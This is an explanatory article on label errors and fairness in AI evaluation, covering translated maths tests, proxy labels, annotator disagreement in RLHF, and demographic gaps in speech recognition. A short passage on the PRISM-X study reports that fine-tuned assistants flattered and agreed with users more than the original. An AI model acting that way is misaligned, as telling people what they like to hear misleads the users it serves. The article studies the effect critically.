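Tests of language models can contain label errors too. In a translated test, the recorded answer may be right for the English question but wrong for its translation. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports such errors in MGSM, a widely used set of 250 school mathematics problems professionally translated into ten languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English but only 80.0% in French, which is surprising because so much French text is available for training.

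Part of the difference came from translation errors in the questions. One German translation asked how many girls were in the scouts, while the English asked how many were not. Another turned "5 less" into "5 times less". A model that read the German correctly would be marked wrong on these questions.

The scoring program caused other errors. It deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point, which works for English numbers but not for French ones. It read "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. It also failed to recognise Bengali numerals, which some models used in their answers.

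Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and the scoring separately, so their results show how much each contributed. The table gives the gap in accuracy between English and the other language, in percentage points:

| Model and language | Original test | New scoring only | Corrected questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 | 7.6 | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, French | 15.2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
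| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 53.2 | 12.0 | 56.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 22.0 | 21.2 | 20.0 | 18.4 |

The two corrections together removed 93% of the gap for GPT-5 in French, with no change to the model. Most of the gap remained for the smaller GPT OSS 20B in Swahili, so it probably reflects a real weakness in the model.

The evidence on scoring is stronger than the evidence on translation. To find faulty questions, Peter and colleagues looked for those that most strong models failed in translation. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate these questions, or reworded the original, until models could solve them. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the corrections changed 15.8% of the questions on average. Revising questions until models solve them would also remove failures caused by poor understanding of the language, if the new wording happened to be easier.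 But easier wording is unlikely to fully explain why models then solved the questions, because many of the original errors are obvious. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) also links translation errors to lower accuracy, after accounting for faults in the English source and for whether the model had solved the English version.

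Translation does not always lower scores. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) describes earlier work in which translating two related sentences separately reduced the number of words they shared, which gave models a cue to the answer unrelated to the sentences' meaning.

A corrected test can also be too easy to reveal the remaining gaps. The strongest models now solve nearly every MGSM problem in all its languages. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which includes languages with less text available, Qwen 3.5 27B solved 98.4% of the problems in English, 77.0% in Amharic and 73.8% in Igbo. Equal scores in mathematics also do not mean that a model knows the languages equally well. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that most errors on such tests came from faulty reasoning or calculation, not from misunderstanding the question.

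### Proxy labels

A label can be recorded accurately and still measure the wrong thing. When an outcome is hard to measure, developers often use a proxy, something easier to measure that is usually correlated with it. The best-known example, which Petersen and colleagues take from earlier research, is a commercial program that predicted patients' need for health care. Its developers had trained it on past health care costs, which depend on access to care as well as on illness. Because access differed between racial groups, the program learned a severely biased measure of risk.

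Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has easy access to doctors and costs $5,000 a year, while the other has poor access and costs $3,000. A model that predicts both costs exactly has no error according to its labels. If a hospital offers extra help to everyone with a predicted cost above $4,000, only the first patient gets it. Training on more patients with poor access would make the model's predictions of their low costs more precise.

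Arrests are a similar proxy for crime. Ceccon and colleagues note that police tend to target poorer neighbourhoods, so two people who commit the same offence can have different chances of being arrested.

The costs in such a dataset may all be recorded correctly, so an auditor has to compare them with another measure of the outcome. If patients in one group have more chronic illnesses than patients in another group with the same predicted cost, cost probably understates the first group's need. Petersen and colleagues stress that auditors cannot distinguish biased labels from real differences between groups from the data alone. They also need expert knowledge, better labels or a dedicated study.

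### Errors in the group labels

Researchers also need to know which group each person belongs to, and they often have to guess. US regulators have estimated borrowers' race from surnames and addresses when checking lenders for discrimination, because the law generally bars lenders from recording race except for mortgages. Such guesses can be poor. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) compares the guesses of several tools with the race that voters reported themselves. A tool that used only surnames labelled 82.0% of Black voters as White.

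Random errors in group labels usually make the gap between groups look smaller, because each labelled group contains members of the other. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for group A and 20% for group B, the groups are equal in size, and a labelling tool assigns 20% of each group to the other. The measured error rates are then 12% and 18%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.

Errors in guessed race that depend on where people live can instead make a disparity look larger than it is. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, studied car insurance premiums in North Carolina and concluded that using guessed race can shrink or enlarge a measured disparity. For example, a tool that uses addresses may recognise Black people most reliably in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If premiums there are higher for other reasons, the people it labels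 as Black pay more than Black people do on average, so the measured disparity is too large.

Wrong group labels also interfere with balancing. Suppose a dataset has 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and 10% of the group labels in each are wrong. Then 180 people are labelled B, and 90 of them are from A. If a researcher keeps all 180 and randomly draws another 180 from the 820 people labelled A, the dataset looks balanced, but only about 26% of it comes from group B.

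*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) proves for a simplified model that the benefit of balancing shrinks steadily as the share of wrong group labels grows, and disappears when half of them are wrong. This is true of discarding examples from the larger groups and of giving more weight to the smaller ones. The paper also tested balancing on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the groups combined hair colour and sex. Mislabelling sex in 10% of the photographs was enough to make both forms of balancing less effective than a method that didn't use those labels.

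The damage from wrong group labels varies between datasets. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) tested a method that compresses a training set while trying to treat groups equally. When the researchers corrupted half of the group labels, the gap in error rates rose from 15.7 to 38.5 points on a set of face images, but only from 13.0 to 17.9 on a set of coloured digits. Stromberg and colleagues found that wrong group labels had little effect on a set of bird photographs that was already balanced, because the groups needed no rebalancing.

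## Annotators who disagree

Many of the labels used to train language models can't be checked against a physical fact, as a tumour outline can be checked against the tumour's actual edge. Annotators decide whether a comment is offensive, whether a chatbot's reply is safe or which of two answers is better. Careful annotators often label the same item differently because they interpret it differently or have different values. This disagreement can lead a model to perform unequally across groups even when each group supplies the same number of annotators.

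### Disagreement and noise

Some words are slurs when outsiders use them but ordinary speech within the community they refer to. Suppose a social media post contains such a word, and 70% of the available annotators are outsiders who would label the post offensive, while 30% are community members who would label it harmless. All of them label carefully, so their disagreement is not noise.

Extra labels reduce random error. If a question has a right answer and each annotator independently has a 20% chance of getting it wrong, a majority vote of three annotators is wrong about 10% of the time, and a vote of eleven about 1%. But extra labels don't settle what the post means when annotators split 70/30 over whether it is offensive. A majority of three randomly chosen annotators calls it offensive 78% of the time, and a majority of 25 does so 98% of the time. More labels measure the split more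 exactly, but they also make the outsiders' reading more likely to become the label.

In real data it is harder to tell which kind of variation is present. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies HateXplain, which contains 20,148 posts, each labelled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only over whether the post was offensive or hate speech.

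The annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. On those posts, 58% of the pairs who chose different labels highlighted mostly the same words, which suggests that they saw the same evidence but applied different thresholds. This is not conclusive, because a careless annotator would probably highlight the most obvious slur too. With only three annotators, a two-to-one split can also come from a single misreading.

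Annotators disagree about as often when they compare chatbot answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Averages can hide this disagreement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined one of the two datasets, in which two experts and two crowdworkers had judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. The two experts disagreed half the time, yet experts and crowdworkers produced the same ranking of the six models.

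### How a balanced pool produces a gap

Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. The assistant then learns to produce answers that score well. The usual formula for the reward model is

P(X preferred to Y) = e^r(X) / (e^r(X) + e^r(Y))

where r(X) and r(Y) are the scores of the two answers.

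Suppose the pool contains equal numbers of annotators from two groups. In the first group, 90% prefer answer X to answer Y, and in the second, 40% do, so 65% of the pool prefers X. The reward model scores X higher than Y by ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, and an assistant that maximises the score always gives X. The share of people satisfied is then 50 percentage points higher in the first group than in the second, even though the pool was balanced and no label was wrong.

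Training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model gives X and Y equally often, the trained model gives X and Y in the ratio e^(0.62/β) to 1. When β is 1, the trained model gives X 65% of the time, matching the annotator pool. When β is 0.1, it gives X 99.8% of the time.

Changing the groups' shares would do little in this example, because the first group gets its preferred answer through its members' stronger agreement, not their number. If the second group supplies a fraction *s* of the annotators, the pooled preference for X is 0.9 − 0.5*s*, which falls below one half only when *s* is above 80%.

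Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model fitted to pooled comparisons learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares. They also measured how well such a model predicted the choices of two groups with different preferences, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators:

| Ratio of larger to smaller group | Accuracy for larger group | Accuracy for smaller group |
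|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Balancing helped the smaller group a great deal here but lowered the larger group's score by about five points. We would expect this if the two simulated groups had similar levels of internal agreement, unlike the groups in the example.

Annotators who prefer Y may still find X acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examines what pooled preferences measure when several answers to a prompt are acceptable. If most of the second group would also have accepted X, the 50-point gap in first choices overstates the harm.

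### Whose judgement becomes the label

Balancing annotators by race or sex balances their views only if those views divide along the same lines. In the larger of two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). Black and white annotators differed less, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

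Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to find posts in African American English more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. The annotators' politics mattered more. In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than other annotators did. They also rated posts containing a reclaimed slur as markedly more racist. A pool with equal numbers of Black and white annotators could therefore still lean towards one reading of such posts.

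Even when the annotator pool is balanced across the relevant groups, the people a post targets can be outvoted. If five ethnic groups each supply a fifth of the annotators, and five annotators drawn at random label each post, the targeted group will have a majority on only about 6% of posts. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that the targeted group is usually best placed to judge whether a statement harms it. They built a model that predicts which group a text targets and how annotators from that group would rate it. Its average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating was 0.59 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators.

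Their results also support the finding that race is a poor stand-in for opinion. Adding only the annotator's race to the text left the average error in predicting individual ratings at 0.88 points. Adding a full set of demographic details and answers to a survey about online experiences cut it to 0.69.

Most labelling projects use three to five annotators per item. For the *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues at Google instead had 123 Americans each rate the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They aimed to recruit equal numbers from 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. After they removed 19 people for careless work, each conversation had 104 ratings.

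The majority vote differed from a safety expert's label in 34% of the conversations. Only the expert saw a danger in 30% of conversations, and only the majority did in 4%. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they are not a neutral standard. But a majority vote would produce this imbalance if many conversations worried a sizeable minority of raters, because a reply that 40 of the 104 raters consider unsafe is still labelled "safe".

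People also differ in which models they prefer. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. They simulated panels of 100 Americans who choose one model for everyone. Compared with representative panels, all-white panels appeared to choose models that suited the US sample slightly better on average but non-white people less well. No model was the favourite more than 45% of the time when shown beside three others, so whichever model was chosen, most people would have preferred another.

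### Reward models and African American English

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models perform worse on African American English (AAE). They translated 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, from mainstream English into AAE, using rules that AAE speakers had checked. Seventeen reward models picked the preferred answer less often in the translated version, by four points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When the prompt was in AAE, all 17 gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English.

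The translations may account for part of this. In an earlier check, readers rated text produced by one set of the translation rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and a reward model may give a lower score to any text that reads oddly. On 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Those texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, so they were not a fair test either.

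It is also unclear whether annotator disagreement caused the drop. Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the preference data, which points to under-representation. They did not compare reward models trained on the judgements of different annotators. Speakers of African American English also may not object to replies in mainstream English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which these speakers rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

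### Varied annotators, similar answers

Recruiting annotators with different views does not help if the answers they compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes to a chatbot about a bereavement. Some users would prefer a religious reply and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, a religious annotator can only choose the best of those, and the reward model never learns that they wanted a religious one.

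The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies written to express opposite values, such as tradition and secularism, or security and self-expression. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. People's choices spread across all the combinations of values, while the models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive. When a model produced four answers to a prompt, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average.

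Some of the spread among people is probably noise, since each person answered only about 14 relevant questions and random choices would also scatter around the middle. This noise does not affect the finding that the models' answers were alike.

To test whether the similarity matters for training, Zhang and colleagues took the prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose the answer closest to a given value, as a perfectly consistent annotator might. Fine-tuning on these choices barely moved a model towards that value, even when the answers came from PRISM's original 21 models. They then asked a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values". Models fine-tuned on choices among these answers beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because GPT-4o also judged the results, the experiment shows that models could learn the preferences but doesn't establish that real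 users were happier.

The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. In PRISM, only one person judged each prompt.

### Methods that keep several views

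The example with answers X and Y shows what the main alternatives to a single pooled reward could achieve:

| Method | First group satisfied | Second group satisfied | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward, always X | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Maximise the worse-off group's satisfaction | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Separate reward and answer for each group | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Each person's own preferred answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

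The second row shows the result of giving X half of the time and Y the other half. This closes the gap mostly by making the first group worse off, since it loses 40 points while the second gains ten. Giving each group its own answer leaves neither worse off than under the pooled reward, but a gap of 30 points remains because members of the second group disagree with each other.

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a version of the second method. Their program sorts annotators into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then retraining each model on its group. The assistant then trains on whichever group's reward is currently lowest. In one experiment, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the new method's reviews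 were both positive and short.

Those two wishes are compatible, so the model could satisfy both groups. When wishes conflict, as with X and Y, the method can only change how dissatisfaction is divided between the groups. It also has to compare scores between groups, but the reward model's formula does not make them comparable. Adding ten points to every score in one group leaves all of that group's predicted preferences unchanged, but can change which group counts as worse off. The simulated annotators also fell into two distinct groups, but the weak link between race and opinion in the toxicity studies suggests that real people may not.

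Another approach is to predict each annotator's labels separately, which avoids having to choose groups. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) found that this matched or beat training on majority labels in seven subjective tasks. Later results are mixed. When Muhumuza and colleagues tried it on HateXplain with 106 annotators, accuracy on disputed posts fell from 57.9% to 54.5%, although the model became much less confident in its wrong answers about whether posts were offensive or hateful.

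The test was a poor one for this method because it averaged the predictions for all the annotators, which discards their differences again, and scored the result against the majority label. When a panel splits two to one, a randomly chosen member agrees with the majority only 67% of the time. A more basic objection is that there is too little data per annotator. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces this problem by training on clusters of annotators who tend to agree, and reports better results than majority votes or separate models for each annotator.

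Personalisation is the most far-reaching approach, because it adapts the assistant to each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that people can be in the minority on several matters at once. If 70% of users share the majority's taste in each of formality, length and tone, and these tastes are unrelated, only 34% are in the majority on all three.

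The best test so far found a small benefit from personalization. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 of the PRISM participants back after two years and had them talk to four versions of Meta's Llama model without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, a version fine-tuned on everyone's pooled preferences scored 4.3 points higher than the original, and a version that had also learned each participant's own preferences scored 5.8 points higher. Pooled data from a varied group therefore accounted for about three quarters of the improvement. A version given a description of the user in its prompt scored 3.6 points lower than the original, largely because its replies were shorter.

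Personalisation may be able to do more than this experiment showed. The typical PRISM participant had made only 19 comparisons, and the answers came from the models that Zhang and colleagues found too similar to teach differences in values. But both fine-tuned versions also flattered and agreed with users more than the original did, and participants rated such replies higher. Personalisation may therefore teach an assistant to say what a person likes to hear, which may serve that person worse in the long run.

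### When a disagreement deserves less weight

A dissenting label sometimes reflects no stable view, although all these methods assume it expresses one worth preserving. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes choose an answer without having a preference, because the task requires a choice. The PRISM-X participants both rated and ranked the four models after each set of conversations, and the top-rated model was also the top-ranked one only 69% of the time. If people's own judgments are this inconsistent within minutes, some of the disagreement between people must be noise too.

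Other annotators are mistaken about facts. Suppose annotators compare two answers about whether antibiotics cure flu, and 60% of one group prefers the answer that says yes. Flu is caused by a virus, which antibiotics don't kill, so that answer is wrong however many people choose it. A method that maximises the worse-off group's reward could still push the assistant towards the wrong answer, and a personalised assistant could learn to give it to everyone who already believes it.

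One way to filter out mistakes is to give less weight to labels that differ sharply from the general view. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does this when training reward models for particular cultures. A label counts for less the more strongly a global reward model favours the other answer, because large disagreements are more likely to be errors. This would reduce the influence of the claim about antibiotics, but also that of a culture's views wherever they differ most from everyone else's, which is where a separate reward model is most useful.

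*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether a task behaves as though it has one shared answer or as though individuals consistently differ. The result can help developers decide whether to combine the labels or model them separately, but a consistent belief can still be false, as when a group is consistently wrong about antibiotics.

Asking raters about facts and values separately would help more. The DICES raters answered one question about misinformation and others about harm, bias and political content, but the overall rating combined these judgements by counting a conversation as unsafe if a rater said yes to any question. If developers kept the answers separate, they could check the factual ones against evidence and use methods for divided preferences only on the rest.

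The majority can be wrong about the facts. In the reclaimed slur example, the 30% who call the post harmless know how speakers in their community use the word, and the other 70% may not. Telling the 70% about that usage and asking them to label the post again would show how much of the disagreement came from missing knowledge and how much from different views about what is offensive.

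## Speech recognition with equal numbers of speakers

Speech recognition is a good place to test whether equal numbers of speakers lead to equal error rates. Researchers can choose whose voices go into the training data. People can also check a transcript against the recording, so they disagree about the right answer less often than they do about whether a post is offensive or a chatbot's reply is good.

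### From sound to words

A speech recogniser cuts a recording into slices lasting a few hundredths of a second. A network called the encoder turns each slice into a vector (a long list of numbers), and each of its layers revises the vectors using the surrounding sound. By the last layers, the vectors for one phoneme (a unit of sound, such as the "b" in "bat") should lie close together whoever is speaking. A decoder then turns the vectors into text.

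*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compares nine recognisers that use three kinds of decoder. The simplest kind picks a character or a blank for each slice of audio and has no information about which words are likely. The second kind, used in OpenAI's Whisper, writes the text piece by piece, and it learned which words tend to follow each other from 680,000 hours of transcribed speech. The newest systems pass the encoder's vectors to a language model already trained on large amounts of text.

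A group can lose accuracy at any stage. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* by Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) reports that telephone codecs, which compress speech for transmission, degrade women's speech more than men's before the recogniser starts. Within the recogniser, the encoder can produce less distinct vectors for some speakers, and the decoder can add words that nobody said. With Indian-accented speakers, the largest version of Whisper added 9.6 words for every 100 spoken, compared with about one for US accents. It transcribed a sentence about an army officer as "the 1st day of the 1st day of", over and over. A medium-sized version added only 1.5 per 100 for the same Indian-accented recordings.

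Differences in wording do not explain every gap. According to Ginjala and colleagues, everyone in Meta's Fair-Speech dataset reads the same sentences. All nine recognisers tested on it still had their highest word error rate for Black speakers. The most accurate recogniser had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. Nobody had balanced the training data of these systems, so the comparison cannot show what balancing would do.

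### Changing the share of women

*Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2019) found that speech recognition was worse for women than for men in French radio and television recordings, where women made up 35% of the speakers. The shortage of women was one possible cause, but speakers also differed in how practised they were at talking on air.

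The team next turned to LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings in which everyone reads aloud. For *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2021), they trained a recogniser from scratch on 3,816 recordings, of which women had read 30%, 50% or 70%. They also trained one on men alone and one on women alone, with 2,671 recordings each. The table gives the average word error rates on new speakers:

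| Recordings read by women | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.7% | 9.1% | 5.6 points |
| 30% | 10.9% | 8.3% | 2.6 points |
| 50% | 11.0% | 9.1% | 1.9 points |
| 70% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 1.3 points |
| 100% | 10.9% | 12.7% | −1.8 points |

The gap between men and women narrowed with every increase in the share of women among the training speakers, but it was still almost two points when the numbers were equal. The recogniser worked better for women than for men only when it was trained without any male speakers.

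Garnerin and colleagues then kept the data at 50% women and drew different speakers. The overall error rate was 10.2% with the original balanced set, 9.3% with a second and 7.7% with a third. That range is about twice the range across the sets with 30%, 50% and 70% women. They concluded that the choice of individuals mattered more than the balance of the sexes. This is true of overall accuracy, but the gap between women and men varied less, with women's error rate 1.5 to 2.1 points higher than men's for all three balanced sets.

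All of these results come from the same 40 test speakers, and a different 40 might have shown a different gap. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here δ is the true gap and σ is the standard deviation of the error rate from speaker to speaker. For a test at the usual 5% threshold with an 80% chance of detecting the gap, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. If σ is 15 points, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 35 speakers per group. Even if σ were only 5 points, detecting a two-point gap would take 98 speakers per group. Extra recordings of the same people help only a little, because they add no new voices. Garnerin's team counted each of 87 recordings separately in its significance tests, which makes the results look more certain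 than they are.

### Eleven mixes and an irregular pattern

ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, started from a small version of Whisper that OpenAI had already trained. They fine-tuned it on LibriSpeech eleven times, raising the share of women from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points and using 2,671 recordings each time. They balanced the number of recordings, not the number of speakers or hours. Their test set had 17 women and 16 men. These are the word error rates for some of the mixes:

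| Recordings read by women | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.69% | 9.07% | 10.26% |
| 0% | 8.48% | 8.42% | 8.45% |
| 10% | 8.15% | 9.62% | 8.88% |
| 50% | 8.50% | 8.94% | 8.72% |
| 60% | 9.07% | 9.16% | 9.12% |
| 70% | 7.49% | 7.68% | 7.58% |
| 80% | 9.59% | 10.23% | 9.91% |
| 100% | 7.62% | 9.51% | 8.56% |

Error rates for men and women were closest when the fine-tuning data contained no women. Both groups had their lowest error rates when women made up 70% of the data, and ElGhazaly and colleagues recommend a share of about 60% to 70%. But the overall error rate fell by 1.5 points between 60% and 70%, then rose by 2.3 points between 70% and 80%. Changing a tenth of the recordings is unlikely to have such large and opposite effects. Each mix had only one training run, so chance is a more likely explanation.

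The team also looked for other causes. The texts in every mix were about equally difficult and about equally similar to the test texts. Sets dominated by one sex covered a narrower range of pitch, which the team thought might explain their higher error rates. But the all-male set, which had few high voices, gave a lower overall error rate than the balanced set.

Whisper's earlier training probably explains why it did not need women in the fine-tuning data. It had already been trained on a vast amount of speech, and fine-tuning on 2,671 audiobook recordings did not erase what it had learned about women's voices. Garnerin's recogniser, trained only on men's speech, had an error rate 5.6 points higher for women than for men. A balanced fine-tuning set is only a small part of the data that a pretrained model like Whisper has learned from, and the balance of the rest is often unknown.

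*Don't speak too fast* (2021) describes models whose earlier training used unlabelled speech with different shares of men and women. Balanced data generally gave the best results, and accuracy on women dropped rapidly as the share of men became very high. Adding a little speech from the scarcer sex brought performance back to about the level of balanced training, and sometimes above it, so a few recordings may be enough even at this stage.

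### Misplaced sounds and scattered sounds

If a gap remains after the data is balanced, the encoder may be representing one group's speech less well. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The encoder may put a group's phonemes in a different place from everyone else's, or it may put them in the right place on average but with more scatter. This resembles the division of error into bias and variance, but it concerns the positions of sounds within one trained model.

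Suppose each vector is a single number. For group A, "b" sounds centre on 0 and "p" sounds on 10, both with a standard deviation of 2. A classifier trained on A puts the boundary at 5 and gets 0.6% of A's sounds wrong. Now consider two versions of group B. In one, B's sounds are misplaced by 4, so they centre on 4 and 14. In the other, they centre on 0 and 10 but have a standard deviation of 5. The table shows the share of B's sounds that the classifier gets wrong:

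| Group B's sounds | Trained on A | Trained on equal amounts of A and B | Trained on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced | 15.4% | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| Scattered | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Retraining the classifier distinguishes the two problems, which otherwise look almost the same. When sounds are misplaced, the boundary moves to 7 after balanced training and to 9 after training on B alone. When sounds are scattered, the best boundary stays at 5 whatever the mix of training data.

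Herron and colleagues ran this kind of test on six encoders. They used recordings of similar quality from 951 people, and compared men with women only among adult native speakers, so that age and accent would not distort the result. They froze each encoder and trained a probe, a simple classifier that identifies the phoneme from its vector. They trained one set of probes on equal numbers of speakers from each group, and another on a single group with the same total number of speakers. They repeated each experiment five times, mostly with different speakers.

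After balanced training, the best encoder layers still gave unequal F1 scores. The gaps below are percentage differences between the best-served and worst-served groups, across the six encoders:

| Comparison | Gap | Better served |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.03% to 0.9% | No significant difference |
| White and African American speakers | 1.9% to 3.5% | White speakers |
| Adults and children | 2.7% to 4.2% | Adults |
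| Native US, Latino and Asian speakers | 4.5% to 7.7% | Native US speakers |

Training probes on a single group rarely changed which group did best. Probes trained only on children did worse than probes trained on balanced data, even on children, and probes trained only on African American speakers did not help those speakers. Latino and Asian speakers gained slightly from probes trained on their own group, mostly in the early layers, which suggests that the encoders do misplace some of these speakers' sounds.

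The team also measured scatter directly. For each speaker they took 30 examples of a phoneme and calculated the distance from each example to its three nearest neighbours among the others. The distances were larger for children than for adults and for African American speakers than for white speakers. For most phonemes, distances in the final layers were also larger for Latino and Asian speakers than for native US speakers. Women and men had similar distances. Phonemes with larger distances were harder to recognise in every encoder. Herron's team concluded that scatter probably contributes more to the gaps than misplacement does.

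This is good evidence that a balanced classifier cannot repair the encoder's output, but it does not show that balancing the encoder's own training data would fail. Only the probes were trained on balanced data. An encoder may scatter children's sounds because it was trained on few recordings of children, in which case more of those recordings could reduce the scatter.

Some of the scatter may also arise because the encoder misplaces each person's sounds differently. If it shifts one child's sounds one way and another's the opposite way, training on children as a group will not help, although a classifier adapted to each child might. Labelling errors may also contribute, because a program marked where each phoneme began and ended. If it made more mistakes for children or people with an accent, their sounds would look more scattered than they are.

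### Gaps that begin in the first layer

A companion study, *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (Herron, Hjuler and colleagues, 2026), trained a simple decoder on each layer of eight encoders. Recognition was already slightly worse for children and non-native speakers in the first layer. As the error rate fell in later layers, the gaps grew, and they were close to their largest in the layers that recognised words best. Fine-tuning the encoders on transcribed English improved accuracy but barely changed the gaps, even with a method that trains the final layers to hide who is speaking.

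The growth of the gaps is partly arithmetic. If a decoder gets nearly every word wrong for adults, it has little room to do worse for children. Ginjala and colleagues saw the same effect when they silenced 30% of each recording. Error rates rose for everyone, and the ratio of the worst-served ethnic group's error rate to the best-served group's shrank in all nine recognisers.

One of the eight encoders was trained only on French speech and another on 53 languages, yet both showed the same pattern as the encoders trained on English. The French encoder's training data contained no English speech, so a surplus of native English speakers cannot explain why it represented non-native English speech less well. Herron and colleagues suggest that some groups in the test recordings are inherently harder to model. That is plausible for accents, but the argument is weaker for age, because a French collection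 may contain as few children as an English one.

### The same system trained again

Most experiments on balance train one model per mix of data, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the mix from chance. The best evidence on the size of that chance variation comes from Ginjala and colleagues, who adapted an existing speech recogniser, Granite-Speech, using 460 hours of LibriSpeech and repeated the training with six seeds. The error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, differed by 4.68 points between the lowest and highest runs.

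The researchers compared the seed's effect with that of how much the system compresses the sound before passing it to the language model. They trained nine versions, combining three seeds with three levels of compression. For the normalised gap between ethnic groups (the difference between the worst and best error rates, divided by the overall rate), the seed explained 85.3% of the variation and compression 8.3%. For the gap between the sexes, the seed explained 9.4% and compression 87.5%. The results for age were similar to those for sex. These percentages would change if the seed were compared with a different design choice, so they do not mean that 85% of any ethnic gap is due to chance.

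An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. Across the six seeds, the error rate varied by 0.04 points on a set of clear LibriSpeech recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The seed with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice. Garnerin's team had retrained its recogniser with three seeds and found no significant difference, but it checked only the overall error rate on LibriSpeech.

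Ginjala and colleagues used the spread between seeds to calculate how much two systems must differ for a comparison of single runs to be meaningful. For ethnicity, the two systems' normalised gaps must differ by more than 0.30. For example, a system with error rates of 10% for the worst-served group, 4% for the best-served and 6% overall has a normalised gap of (10 − 4) / 6 = 1.0. A second system with the same best and overall rates would need a worst rate below 8.2% to count as fairer.

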